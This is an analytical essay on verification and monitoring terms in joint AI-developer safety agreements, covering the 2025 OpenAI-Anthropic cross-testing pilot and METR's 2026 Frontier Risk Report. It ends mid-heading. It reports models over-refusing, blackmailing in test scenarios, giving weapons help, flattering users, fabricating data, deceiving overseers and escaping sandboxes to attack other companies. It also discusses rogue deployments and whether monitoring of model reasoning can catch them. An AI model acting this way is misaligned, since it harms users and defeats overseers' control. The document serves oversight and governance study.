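# Verification and monitoring terms in joint safety agreements among AI developers

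## What a joint safety agreement must settle about checking

A joint safety agreement among AI developers is a promise by two or more competing companies to take the same precautions in building and using powerful AI systems. They might promise to test every model for dangerous abilities before release, to guard it against theft, or to stop work on it if a test goes badly. Each company has reason to wonder whether its competitors are keeping the promise, so the agreement needs terms on checking. *Verification* means establishing whether a developer's claim or promise is true, using evidence the developer does not control alone. *Monitoring* means continuing or repeated observation, rather than a single check.

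The companies concerned are frontier developers, which make the most capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. A developer makes a model in a *training run*, a computation that can last weeks or months and that adjusts a vast set of numbers until the model performs well. Engineers save the numbers at intervals, and each saved copy is a *checkpoint*. A checkpoint runs much as a finished model does, so an outsider who can test checkpoints may catch a dangerous ability during the training run. *Internal deployment* is the developer's own use of a model, for instance to write code or run experiments, often before public release. Checks on released products miss everything that happens before release, when harm can already start. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a secure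 test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* lists this among several incidents at OpenAI.

Suppose a developer thinks its newest model needs three more months of testing. If it waits alone, it may lose customers, investors and researchers to a rival that does not wait, and the public gains little because the rival's model comes out anyway. If all the developers wait, none falls behind. A developer can therefore prefer a joint delay to a race, but still prefer racing to waiting alone. An agreement to wait is useful to each developer only if it can find out whether the others are waiting too.

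In July 2026 employees of the frontier developers published an open letter saying that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asking for US government support (Fortune, 2026). According to the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, disputes the premise, arguing in September that developers already have strong incentives of their own to move at a safe pace (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). A joint agreement adds little if he is right, but if he is wrong about even one leading developer, the others will go back to competing on speed.

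Here, *security* means the protection that members and the public gain because dangerous practice or a breach of the agreement would come to light. Writing on arms control and inspection more often uses the word in this sense. In the AI industry, it usually means keeping secrets such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code and customers' data from thieves and spies. Here that is *information security*. The two can conflict, since an inspector who reads a developer's code makes a hidden breach less likely and a leak more likely. Security is also in tension with a developer's *autonomy*, its freedom to keep secrets, set its own schedule and make its own decisions. *Intrusiveness* is how far a check reaches into a developer's systems, staff, secrets and decisions.

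### Four forms of joint arrangement

In *reciprocal testing*, developers test each other's models directly. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a frontier developer, proposed in September 2026 that competing developers do this before each release, according to Fladgate's summary of the month. People who build frontier models are among the best at finding faults in them. But the tested company most wants to hide its methods from these same people, and they benefit if a rival's release is delayed.

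In a second form, several developers use the same outside *evaluator*, an organisation that tests models or reviews a developer's practices. The evaluator has no model of its own to sell, and it can apply the same tests at every developer, which makes the results comparable. But separate contracts with the same evaluator do not make a joint agreement. If each developer negotiates its own terms, the evaluator may see training data at one company and only a finished product at another, and the results can't be compared where the access differs.

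Developers can also make matching public pledges, in which one company announces what it will do and its rivals promise to do the same. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic's move to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Pledges are quick, and lawyers don't have to reconcile two drafts. But each company carries out its pledge through its own contracts, so two developers may use the same words for quite different arrangements.

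The most formal option is a membership body that sets common rules, has some power to check whether members follow them, and can expel members. The existing industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, is not such a body. Its report on third-party assessments describes what member firms do or are considering, and states that it is not meant to prescribe standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been exploring a stronger, self-regulatory body modeled on the US regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cites sources saying the companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

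### The terms, loose and strict

The developers have to settle the same seven matters whichever form they choose. The clauses below are invented. "Member" means a developer that has joined the agreement.

| Matter | Loose clause | Strict clause |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be checked | "Members will test their models responsibly before release." | "If a checkpoint scores above the agreed limit on the agreed cyber-attack test, the member will halt the training run until the evaluator confirms that the agreed safeguards work." |
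| Who checks and who pays | "Each member will choose and pay an outside evaluator." | "Members will pay into a common fund. A board on which no member sits will assign an evaluator to each member for two years." |
| Access to models, documents and staff | "The member will let the evaluator query its released models and will answer written questions." | "The evaluator may test any checkpoint, read training and incident records, and interview any employee without a manager present." |
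| Timing and notice | "The evaluator will visit once a year, on a date both sides accept." | "The evaluator may arrive at 24 hours' notice. The member will report any serious incident within three days, and the evaluator may then inspect at once." |
| Publication and redaction | "The evaluator will publish only with the member's written approval." | "The evaluator will publish within 60 days. The member may black out trade secrets and details useful to attackers. The evaluator will mark each deletion and state whether it affects the conclusions." |
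| Protection of secrets | "The evaluator will treat what it learns as confidential." | "The evaluator's staff will read code and training data only on the member's premises, will take no copies, and will tell other members only whether the claim holds." |
| Consequence of a breach | "Members will discuss any breach in good faith." | "The evaluator will notify all members of a breach within a day. The member will stop the activity, and the others may expel it if it has not done so within 30 days." |

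Nobody can break the loose promise in the first row, because no evidence could show that a company had failed to test "responsibly". The strict version names a test, a limit and an act. The evidence needed also depends on what the claim is about. To check that a model scores below a limit, an evaluator can rerun the test, though the Frontier Model Forum says this may require a near-identical version of the model and complete notes on the original procedure, both often hard to get. To check that nobody used the model internally before testing ended, the evaluator needs evidence from logs and people. Policy documents are not enough because, as the Forum concedes, they describe how a safeguard is meant to work, not how it works in practice.

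Choosing and paying the evaluator raises an old concern from financial auditing, that a firm which depends on its client for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties, that standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for a lenient reviewer, and that staff observe a waiting period before moving between an evaluator and a developer. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make evaluators less dependent on the companies they examine. A common fund is one possible answer, but it would not create more evaluators, and according to the Forum, few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

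The terms on access vary the most in how intrusive they are. At the low end, the evaluator uses an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends questions to a model and gets answers back. The evaluator can see how the model responds but not how the developer trained it. At the high end is *employee-level access*, roughly what the developer's own risk teams have: internal tools, documents and colleagues to question. The Forum says that evaluators should receive the minimum information necessary and that developers should protect training data and model weights. Brundage and colleagues ask for deep access to model internals, training processes, records of governance, staff and information on how computing power is allocated, in proportion to the confidence that the audit should provide. Both groups have a stake in the matter, since the Forum's members are the companies that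 evaluators would examine and several of Brundage's co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because how much access is necessary depends on the claim being checked. API access is enough to show that a released model refuses a certain request, but it cannot show that a company halted a training run. Even generous access currently has limits. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, while at the highest an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Members of an agreement written today would therefore still have to trust one another to some degree, even with the strict access clause.

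Yearly inspections suit AI companies less well than factories because developers change their models and the software around them so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose deep periodic reviews for things that change slowly, like governance, reviews after a major release or incident, and automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. An agreement needs a separate clause for *for-cause inspections*, which follow an incident or a suspicion, because a company in the middle of an embarrassing incident is unlikely to agree on a convenient date. The length of notice also matters, because a developer can tidy its records in a month but would have trouble hiding a large training run overnight.

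A publication clause may give the developer an *approval right*, which lets it stop a report altogether, or a *redaction right*, which lets it remove only stated kinds of information. Under an approval right, outsiders can't tell whether a report is missing because the findings were bad or because the evaluator hasn't finished. If the contract fixes a publication date, a missing report is a warning. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted versions for the public provided that the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full text. They would also let companies correct factual errors before publication, which is fair, but the evaluator has to keep this from turning into a negotiation over the conclusions.

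In the row on secrets, the strict clause binds the evaluator. Developers who want more security from an agreement may have to accept tighter information security, because no company will open its code to evaluators who could take it home. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. The problem is worst when the evaluator is a competitor. According to Mint, the draft terms of a reciprocal testing deal that OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated barred each company from retaining the other's data. That protects both companies, but if the tested company later disputes a finding, the evaluator may have little evidence left to support it.

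Consequences raise a legal difficulty that the other terms mostly avoid. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause, notify the others, and resume only after meeting set safety thresholds, while the others pause work on similar models. According to an analysis in Lawfare, such a coordinated pause would be illegal per se if a US court treated it as a restriction of output, and the legal risk varies with how much commitment the scheme demands. Per se illegality means that the companies could not defend the pause by pointing to its benefits. Stronger consequences therefore deter breaches better but may also make the agreement more closely resemble a cartel.

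Joint safety agreements already carry antitrust risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, called himself "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like an attempt to shut out competitors. The same month, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging an agreement to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The allegation is unproven, but company lawyers who read it will prefer parallel pledges to a signed pact.

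### Whether a binding agreement exists

As of early December 2026, no binding agreement among several frontier developers with inspection clauses is publicly known.

The document with the most signatures from leading American companies is the White House Accord, a four-point commitment that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined in September. Duball's report, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord "morally binding" in its headline, while the Semafor article quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls it "nonbinding". On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That deadline leaves open what the auditors may see and publish.

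Ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also joined six governments in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, and promised to permit some independent testing. Google and Meta have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Existing signed contracts are between a developer and its evaluators. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire provide for access to checkpoints, source code, training data and staff "based on what each evaluation needs", as the company put it in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Rival developers cannot enforce such a contract unless it gives them rights of their own.

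The reciprocal testing deal between OpenAI and Anthropic comes closest to a binding agreement between developers. The two companies negotiated it as a legally binding contract, but AzerNEWS and the other press accounts don't make clear whether they ever concluded it. It would cover only those two companies' models that are already on sale.

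## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly tested each other's models once, in a pilot in the summer of 2025. In 2026 they discussed a contract to do it again. The pilot was a voluntary exercise between two research teams and included no safety commitments, but it is the best available evidence on how reciprocal testing between frontier developers works.

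### The 2025 pilot

Each company ran safety tests built for its own models on models that the other already sold. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and two *reasoning models*, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Both companies ran the same tests on their own models for comparison and published their results on 27 August 2025.

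The testers used the ordinary developer API. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models, because testers can't see how a model would answer a dangerous request if a filter blocks it. The results therefore describe the models themselves, not ChatGPT or the Claude app, which have further protections. Access was not quite equal, since OpenAI could read and quote Claude's reasoning, while Bowman and colleagues had to leave out any test that relied on a model's private reasoning text. The companies exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings.

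Anthropic's main tool was an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 that played users in thousands of simulated conversations. Another Claude model scored the transcripts, usually without knowing which model it was scoring. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. They gave detailed help with bombs, drug synthesis and attacks on sporting events, in most cases after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 showed some *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement with the user, which in the worst cases included encouraging apparent delusions. Bowman and colleagues judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well *aligned* overall (behaving as their developers and users would want) as Anthropic's own models, though o4-mini did worse on many of the auditor's measures. But o3 was cautious enough to refuse requests inappropriately in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than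 1% for Sonnet 4.

In a separate set of hand-built scenarios that gave models an opportunity to commit blackmail, o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. The researchers had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their figures can't be compared with those for the other models.

In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to keep a password secret from a user who tried to extract it, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. Another test asked each model 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's staff read the failures by hand, they attributed most of the gap to errors by the automated grader. The very simple trick of asking how people did something harmful in the past worked best against the Claude models. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer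 as much as 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but got more answers wrong.

The last group of tests looked for *scheming*, such as breaking a promise to a supervisor or lying about unfinished work. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Mint later reported that the pilot showed Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers, which seems to conflict with that result.

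Both companies warned against using the results to rank models. OpenAI had developed almost all of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had designed the blackmail scenarios around known problems with Claude. A test built around one model's weaknesses can miss another's. Anthropic also ran most of its tests in software it had tuned for Claude, which almost certainly explains why GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. Bowman and colleagues treat the blackmail results as proof that models will do such things under some prompts, not as a measure of how often they do. Such proof is useful to a developer looking for faults to fix, but an agreement that obliges a member to stop work when a model scores above a limit needs scores that are comparable across companies, which the pilot did not produce.

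Neither company seems to have been greatly surprised by the results. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities, and that the exercise was most useful for confirming its own results and trying unfamiliar scenarios. Confirmation matters more in a joint agreement than in research because other members have little reason to accept a company's own account of its models.

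### The agreement reported in 2026

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, published on 21 September 2026, reported that the companies had discussed making such tests legally binding. According to a summary by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, they and their lawyers had talked earlier in the year about an agreement to run a series of tests for vulnerabilities and potential dangers. Each company would get API access to the other's commercially available models but not to unreleased ones, and neither would retain the other's data.

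Press accounts disagree about what happened next. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, wrote that the companies were still negotiating and that details might change. Mint also wrote in the present tense. Two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal had been "abandoned for unknown reasons", a phrase he took from a summary of the coverage on the podcast The AI Daily Brief.

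These reports all go back to The Information's article, which relied on one person with direct knowledge of the talks. The word "neared" in its headline and the date of the talks fit a stalled deal better than an active one, but they don't show that anyone abandoned it. The safest reading is that lawyers for both companies discussed a draft with the terms above. None of these reports, the latest from 24 September, mentions a signed agreement.

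The companies were still in contact on safety that month. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a safety framework for several weeks, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). He gave no details, so it is unclear whether the testing contract was part of that work.

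### What access to released models can and cannot show

Under the reported terms, a rival could send thousands of requests to a released model and see how it responds. That is enough to check a promise that the model won't help someone build a bomb, and the pilot found failures of this kind. Testing with the filters on shows what an ordinary customer could obtain, while testing with them off shows what the model would do for someone who had bypassed them or stolen the weights. A useful agreement would provide for both, but press accounts of the 2026 draft don't mention filters.

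The tester also has to trust that it is getting the same model as everyone else. A company that relaxes filters for its rival knows which account the rival is using, so a dishonest company could connect that account to a more cautious version of the model. Nobody has suggested that this happened in 2025. The tester could guard against this by repeating some of the tests through an ordinary customer's account.

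Testing through an API can't verify promises about development, because it doesn't reveal anything about training, unfinished safeguards or employees' use of unreleased models. Mint describes a case from OpenAI's training in which an AI agent used an exposed access key to try to retrieve historical data and made the data up when the retrieval failed. OpenAI disclosed this itself, but Anthropic could have tested every OpenAI product on the market without learning of it. Such testing would not have revealed OpenAI's security incidents either, which according to AzerNEWS also included an attack by its agents on the software service RubyGems. A rival might find through the API that a released model tends to break out of test environments, but not that a model had already done so.

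Another weakness is that the companies tested models that were already released, so the results couldn't delay those releases. OpenAI launched GPT-5, its new flagship model, in early August 2025, after Anthropic had finished its tests but before either company published its results.

In July 2026 Elon Musk suggested giving rivals, including Chinese ones, one or two weeks to inspect each new model before release and report risks to the governments in Washington and Beijing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks*. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that in September he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies as participants, but conceded that his rivals had not accepted. This inspection would come earlier than Anthropic's part of the pilot, which covered models already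 in wide use, but it would be shorter, since Anthropic's part ran through June and into July. It would still come after training and perhaps after months of internal deployment.

The promise not to retain data could also weaken the findings. OpenAI discovered its grader's errors by rereading the models' answers. If it had deleted those answers as soon as they were scored, it might have reported a gap that came mostly from grading errors. Leaving the only copy with the tested company would protect that company's secrets but also give it control of the evidence. It would be better for a third party to hold the transcripts until both sides have accepted the findings. How the draft defined "data", and whether it allowed for such an arrangement, is not public.

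### Whether rivals make good inspectors

The best argument for having rivals test each other's models is their skill. Bowman and colleagues point out that much of the research on testing for misalignment happens inside the developers and is published late or not at all. A rival may therefore have tests that no outside evaluator has. Bowman and colleagues add that nobody can explore all the useful scenarios alone. But the errors with tools in the pilot suggest that some of a developer's skill is specific to its own models, and an independent evaluator that works with several companies' models may have less of this problem.

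"The competitors can keep each other honest," Musk told The Economist, and rivals do have a commercial reason to look hard for faults. The pilot offers little support for his argument. Anthropic's researchers rated two OpenAI models at least as highly as their own, and OpenAI's staff explained away most of an apparent weakness in Claude. This may simply be good science, or each company may have been lenient because it knew the other was about to publish on its models. We can't tell which from the reports alone.

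Mutual leniency of this kind worries me less in a one-off research project than it would in a permanent contract.

When only two companies test each other, one that publishes a harsh finding can expect one in return, and both may settle into mild reports. Ehsan warns that two dominant developers certifying each other could raise barriers for smaller firms without making anyone much safer. InfoCom reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, suspects the leaders' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else. Adding members would help, particularly if no company tested the one that tests it, but it would also add to the antitrust risk. Peer inspection is also used in nuclear power, where operators send staff to inspect one another's plants.

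The opposite danger is that a tester wants to embarrass its rival. It could run hundreds of tests, publish the worst answers and time the report for the week of the rival's launch. Exchanging results before publication, as the companies did in 2025, catches honest mistakes but doesn't stop a tester from picking results that make its rival look bad. To prevent that, the agreement would have to fix the tests beforehand and require the tester to publish all the results. In Musk's version, rivals report to governments, which limits the publicity but leaves officials to judge whether a warning is sincere.

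Developers are likely to object most strongly to the risk of leaks. A privileged tester gets what Ehsan calls a map of a model's abilities, protections and failures, and could also use the model's answers for *distillation*, training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. Concern about distillation by Chinese competitors led OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to begin sharing information to detect it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also quarrelled over access. In 2025, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to improve competing products. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI says the dispute is unrelated to the pilot, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic says he would like OpenAI's safety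 researchers to keep their access.

The objection is weak against the reported 2026 terms, however, because any paying customer can already query a commercial model, so a rival would gain little beyond relaxed filters. The terms that made the draft acceptable to both companies also kept it from revealing much. The objection is much stronger against Musk's proposal, which would show unreleased models to the companies best able to copy them.

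Legal liability may deter companies from cross-testing even when the risk of leaks doesn't. Musk has said that the liability "would be enormous" if a developer released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. Ehsan, who quotes the remark, concludes that joining voluntarily leaves a company with a written record of known risks that it wouldn't have if it stayed out. He therefore expects cross-testing to last only if a rule requires it of every company. That is plausible, though the pilot shows that companies will accept some legal risk when the tests are limited and the models are already on sale.

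Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that closely coordinated exercises would remain a small part of their safety testing, because these take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought it more practical to release the tests openly for others to run. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wanted more standardisation, which it thought government testing institutes in the US and UK could help with. A developer can give its best tests to an outside evaluator instead of testing a rival's model itself. This keeps much of the benefit of the developer's skill and removes most of its opportunity to copy, embarrass or go easy on a competitor.

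## One evaluator assessing four developers

In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the same outside evaluator, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), test their most capable internal models. METR is a nonprofit that Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR published the results on 19 May 2026 in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It describes agreements between itself and the companies rather than among the four companies, and its aim was to estimate a risk rather than to check compliance with commitments. But the pilot shows which terms four rivals would accept from one evaluator, and a joint agreement would need many of the same terms.

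The pilot covered the AI *agents* that the companies use internally. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help. METR asked whether these agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

### Why METR assessed companies

Evaluators have mostly tested one model at a time, around its release, as METR did with OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), that assessment inspired METR to work across the whole industry, treating each company as a single entity and combining the results in a public report.

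A check at release misses a model's earlier internal deployment, and some models are never released. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* therefore argues that developers should also give the public some assurance about their unreleased models, without having to reveal everything about them. A model's danger inside a company also depends partly on the company's practices. An agent that works on a developer's code can do more harm if nobody reviews what it writes, and testing the model won't show whether anyone reviews its code.

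METR wants to repeat these assessments periodically. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says this looks like a much more promising way to judge the risk from misaligned models than assessing single models at release. A regular schedule also removes the pressure of a launch date, but the evaluator loses some influence because no launch is waiting on the assessment, so a bad result doesn't force the company to decide what to do about it. The results can also be out of date by the time they appear. METR studied the period from 16 February to 16 March and published nine weeks later.

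### From contract to public report

The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) says it advised METR on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements. A participating company could leave silently at any point until it approved the use of its non-public information. But the agreements gave no company the right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement over some earlier arrangements, which required it to submit its reports for review and approval.

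Each company gave METR, a nonprofit, access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw *chain of thought*, or reasoning text. OpenAI had not shown Anthropic this text in the 2025 pilot. METR used four of its own benchmarks and two others, and set eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

METR also obtained non-public information on what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. Companies privately reported some incidents to METR. METR's *Featured Research* lists technical questions about risk that a developer could answer, as examples of what an evaluator might ask.

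METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR used those facts and public evidence to write a public report of over 300 pages. One week before publication, it sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval, but it made minor edits after reading their comments.

METR wrote in its launch announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, that the companies "had no editorial control". This was true of METR's conclusions, but the companies did control some of the evidence METR could publish to support them.

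### What METR concluded

METR grouped its findings under means, motive and opportunity. On means, it found that agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies. They could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks when success was easy to check, as in optimising code. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgment or stealth.

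On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, it found that the most advanced models reason in ordinary language when a task is hard, which gives monitoring a good chance of working. The companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour.

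METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Business Standard reports that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted several days. This differed somewhat from the scenario METR had assessed, since the target was another company, but it makes the warning look sensible.

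METR's executive summary gives no probability for any of this. "Plausibly" could mean one chance in twenty or better than even, which leaves readers unsure how much to worry. This ambiguity would matter more in a joint agreement whose members promise to stop work when the risk passes a limit. Someone would have to decide when that has happened, and two evaluators could accept every fact in METR's report and still disagree about what is plausible.

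However, a number would have rested largely on METR's judgment, because there are few past cases to calibrate it against. METR instead offers a different kind of precision, a bound on the risk that it says its access allowed it to state without the caveats earlier projects had needed. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that agents cannot keep a rogue deployment going, whereas nobody could have shown from a single spring that an estimate of 10% was wrong. An agreement could use such a bound as its trigger, with members promising to halt internal use of a model if the evaluator can no longer say that the company could shut down a rogue deployment.

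### What the companies could withhold

METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and the exit clause is the best example. Companies received their private reports before approving any disclosure, so a company that disliked its report could leave silently. For a company worried about its reputation, this is nearly as good as a right to approve what is disclosed. There is no sign that any company left this way, but readers couldn't tell if one had, so the four named participants may not be everyone who started.

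Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction explicitly only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. It says that, apart from the cases noted in the report, companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions. Readers therefore know that METR stands by its findings, but they can't tell how much of the supporting evidence was removed. METR concedes that the published text lacks "a number of interesting pieces of color" that backed its key claims. Marking every deletion would have revealed little about the companies and shown readers where the published evidence was thinner.

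METR also did not write the report to rank the four companies. It tried not to invite prominent comparisons of their capability or safety, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An industry-wide finding may be enough for the public and lawmakers, because if agents at leading companies could plausibly go rogue, a legislature has reason to act regardless of which company's agents are worst.

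Members of a joint agreement need to know whether each of the others has kept its promises. Google couldn't learn whether OpenAI had kept a promise from a finding that the quality of monitoring varies across the industry. An evaluator could give members this information privately, without publishing a ranking. METR's pilot had no such step and didn't need one, because the companies had made no joint promise.

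Some of METR's evidence also falls short of verification. METR tested the models and read their reasoning itself. For the companies' monitoring, it relied on what they told it and, at Anthropic, also on a METR researcher who had worked inside the company for some weeks. One reason METR gives for thinking that monitoring would work is that the companies said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. This matters because a model trained to produce tidy reasoning may write something other than what drives its behaviour. But an evaluator can't easily confirm these statements by testing the finished model, and would want to see training records. Access to one very capable model also doesn't prove that the company has no better one.

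METR has long been careful not to overstate its role. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. The 2026 pilot gave METR more access and editorial independence than its previous work for companies, but it still wasn't an audit. A developer that cited the report as proof of its own good conduct would be overstating what METR checked.

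### Money, staff and secrets

No company paid for the assessment, and METR accepts no compensation for work of this kind. Its money comes from foundations, individuals, pooled funds and the UK's AI Security Institute, plus a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, according to METR's *Why donate?* METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest that it can't remove. The companies do give METR free tokens, the units developers use to measure the text their models process. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so it receives something of value beyond what the evaluations require.

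METR attributes the exit clause and its own restraint over redactions to its need for strong working relationships with the companies. Fees, the traditional worry about auditors, can't explain the concessions in this pilot. A reader who commented under the executive summary put it more bluntly, writing that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Donations can't remove that dependence, and neither could a common fund if each member could still refuse access. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how many of the four companies would have joined on stricter terms, and METR may have judged correctly that a weak first report was better than none.

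Staff may be harder to find than money. Barnes points out in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that judging developers' increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for those developers. METR therefore has to compete for researchers with the companies it assesses, and Business Standard reports that METR has struggled to hire enough of them. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a May 2026 message from METR's head that describes the organisation as "woefully under-resourced" for all the evaluations and assessments that companies and governments were requesting. If every member of an agreement relies on one evaluator, a staff shortage there delays everyone's check.

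Sharing an evaluator also puts several rivals' secrets in one place. METR's *How we protect confidential information* is dated 17 February 2026, the day after the assessment period began. METR gives every unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. Staff also learn to avoid less obvious slips, such as confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model, which helps a listener work out which models it does have.

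The same policy forbids staff from using non-public information to comment on developers. Developers will find this reassuring, but it leaves an employee who discovers something alarming with few informal ways to warn anyone. An agreement among developers would therefore have to specify whom the evaluator must tell about such a discovery, and how soon.

METR (2026) disclosed two security near-misses from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had mistakenly left exposed. They failed, and METR increased its spending on security. METR reported no exposure of developers' secrets in either incident, but attackers who can't get into four large companies may instead target the one nonprofit that holds confidential information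 from all of them.

### Whether there has been a second round

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. Its website lists a second exercise, covering August to October, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* report that it concerned only Anthropic. As of early December, no second assessment of all four companies is publicly known, and METR's appeal for donations still describes the first as a pilot.

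METR has published a proposal on the evidence it thinks the public needs from developers about their internal incidents, whether their agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up their research. METR also wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. It has not described any duty on the four companies to take part again. Until they do, the Frontier Risk Report remains a one-time check, and the periodic monitoring METR had in mind depends on each company agreeing to another assessment.

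## METR's employee-level access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, five months after METR published the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team roughly the same access as its own risk staff. This made METR an *embedded evaluator*, meaning an evaluator whose staff work inside the developer for weeks or months. Anthropic has promised ongoing access, whereas the spring pilot covered four companies for a single month. The agreement is only between Anthropic and METR, although OpenAI has promised something similar.

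### The promise

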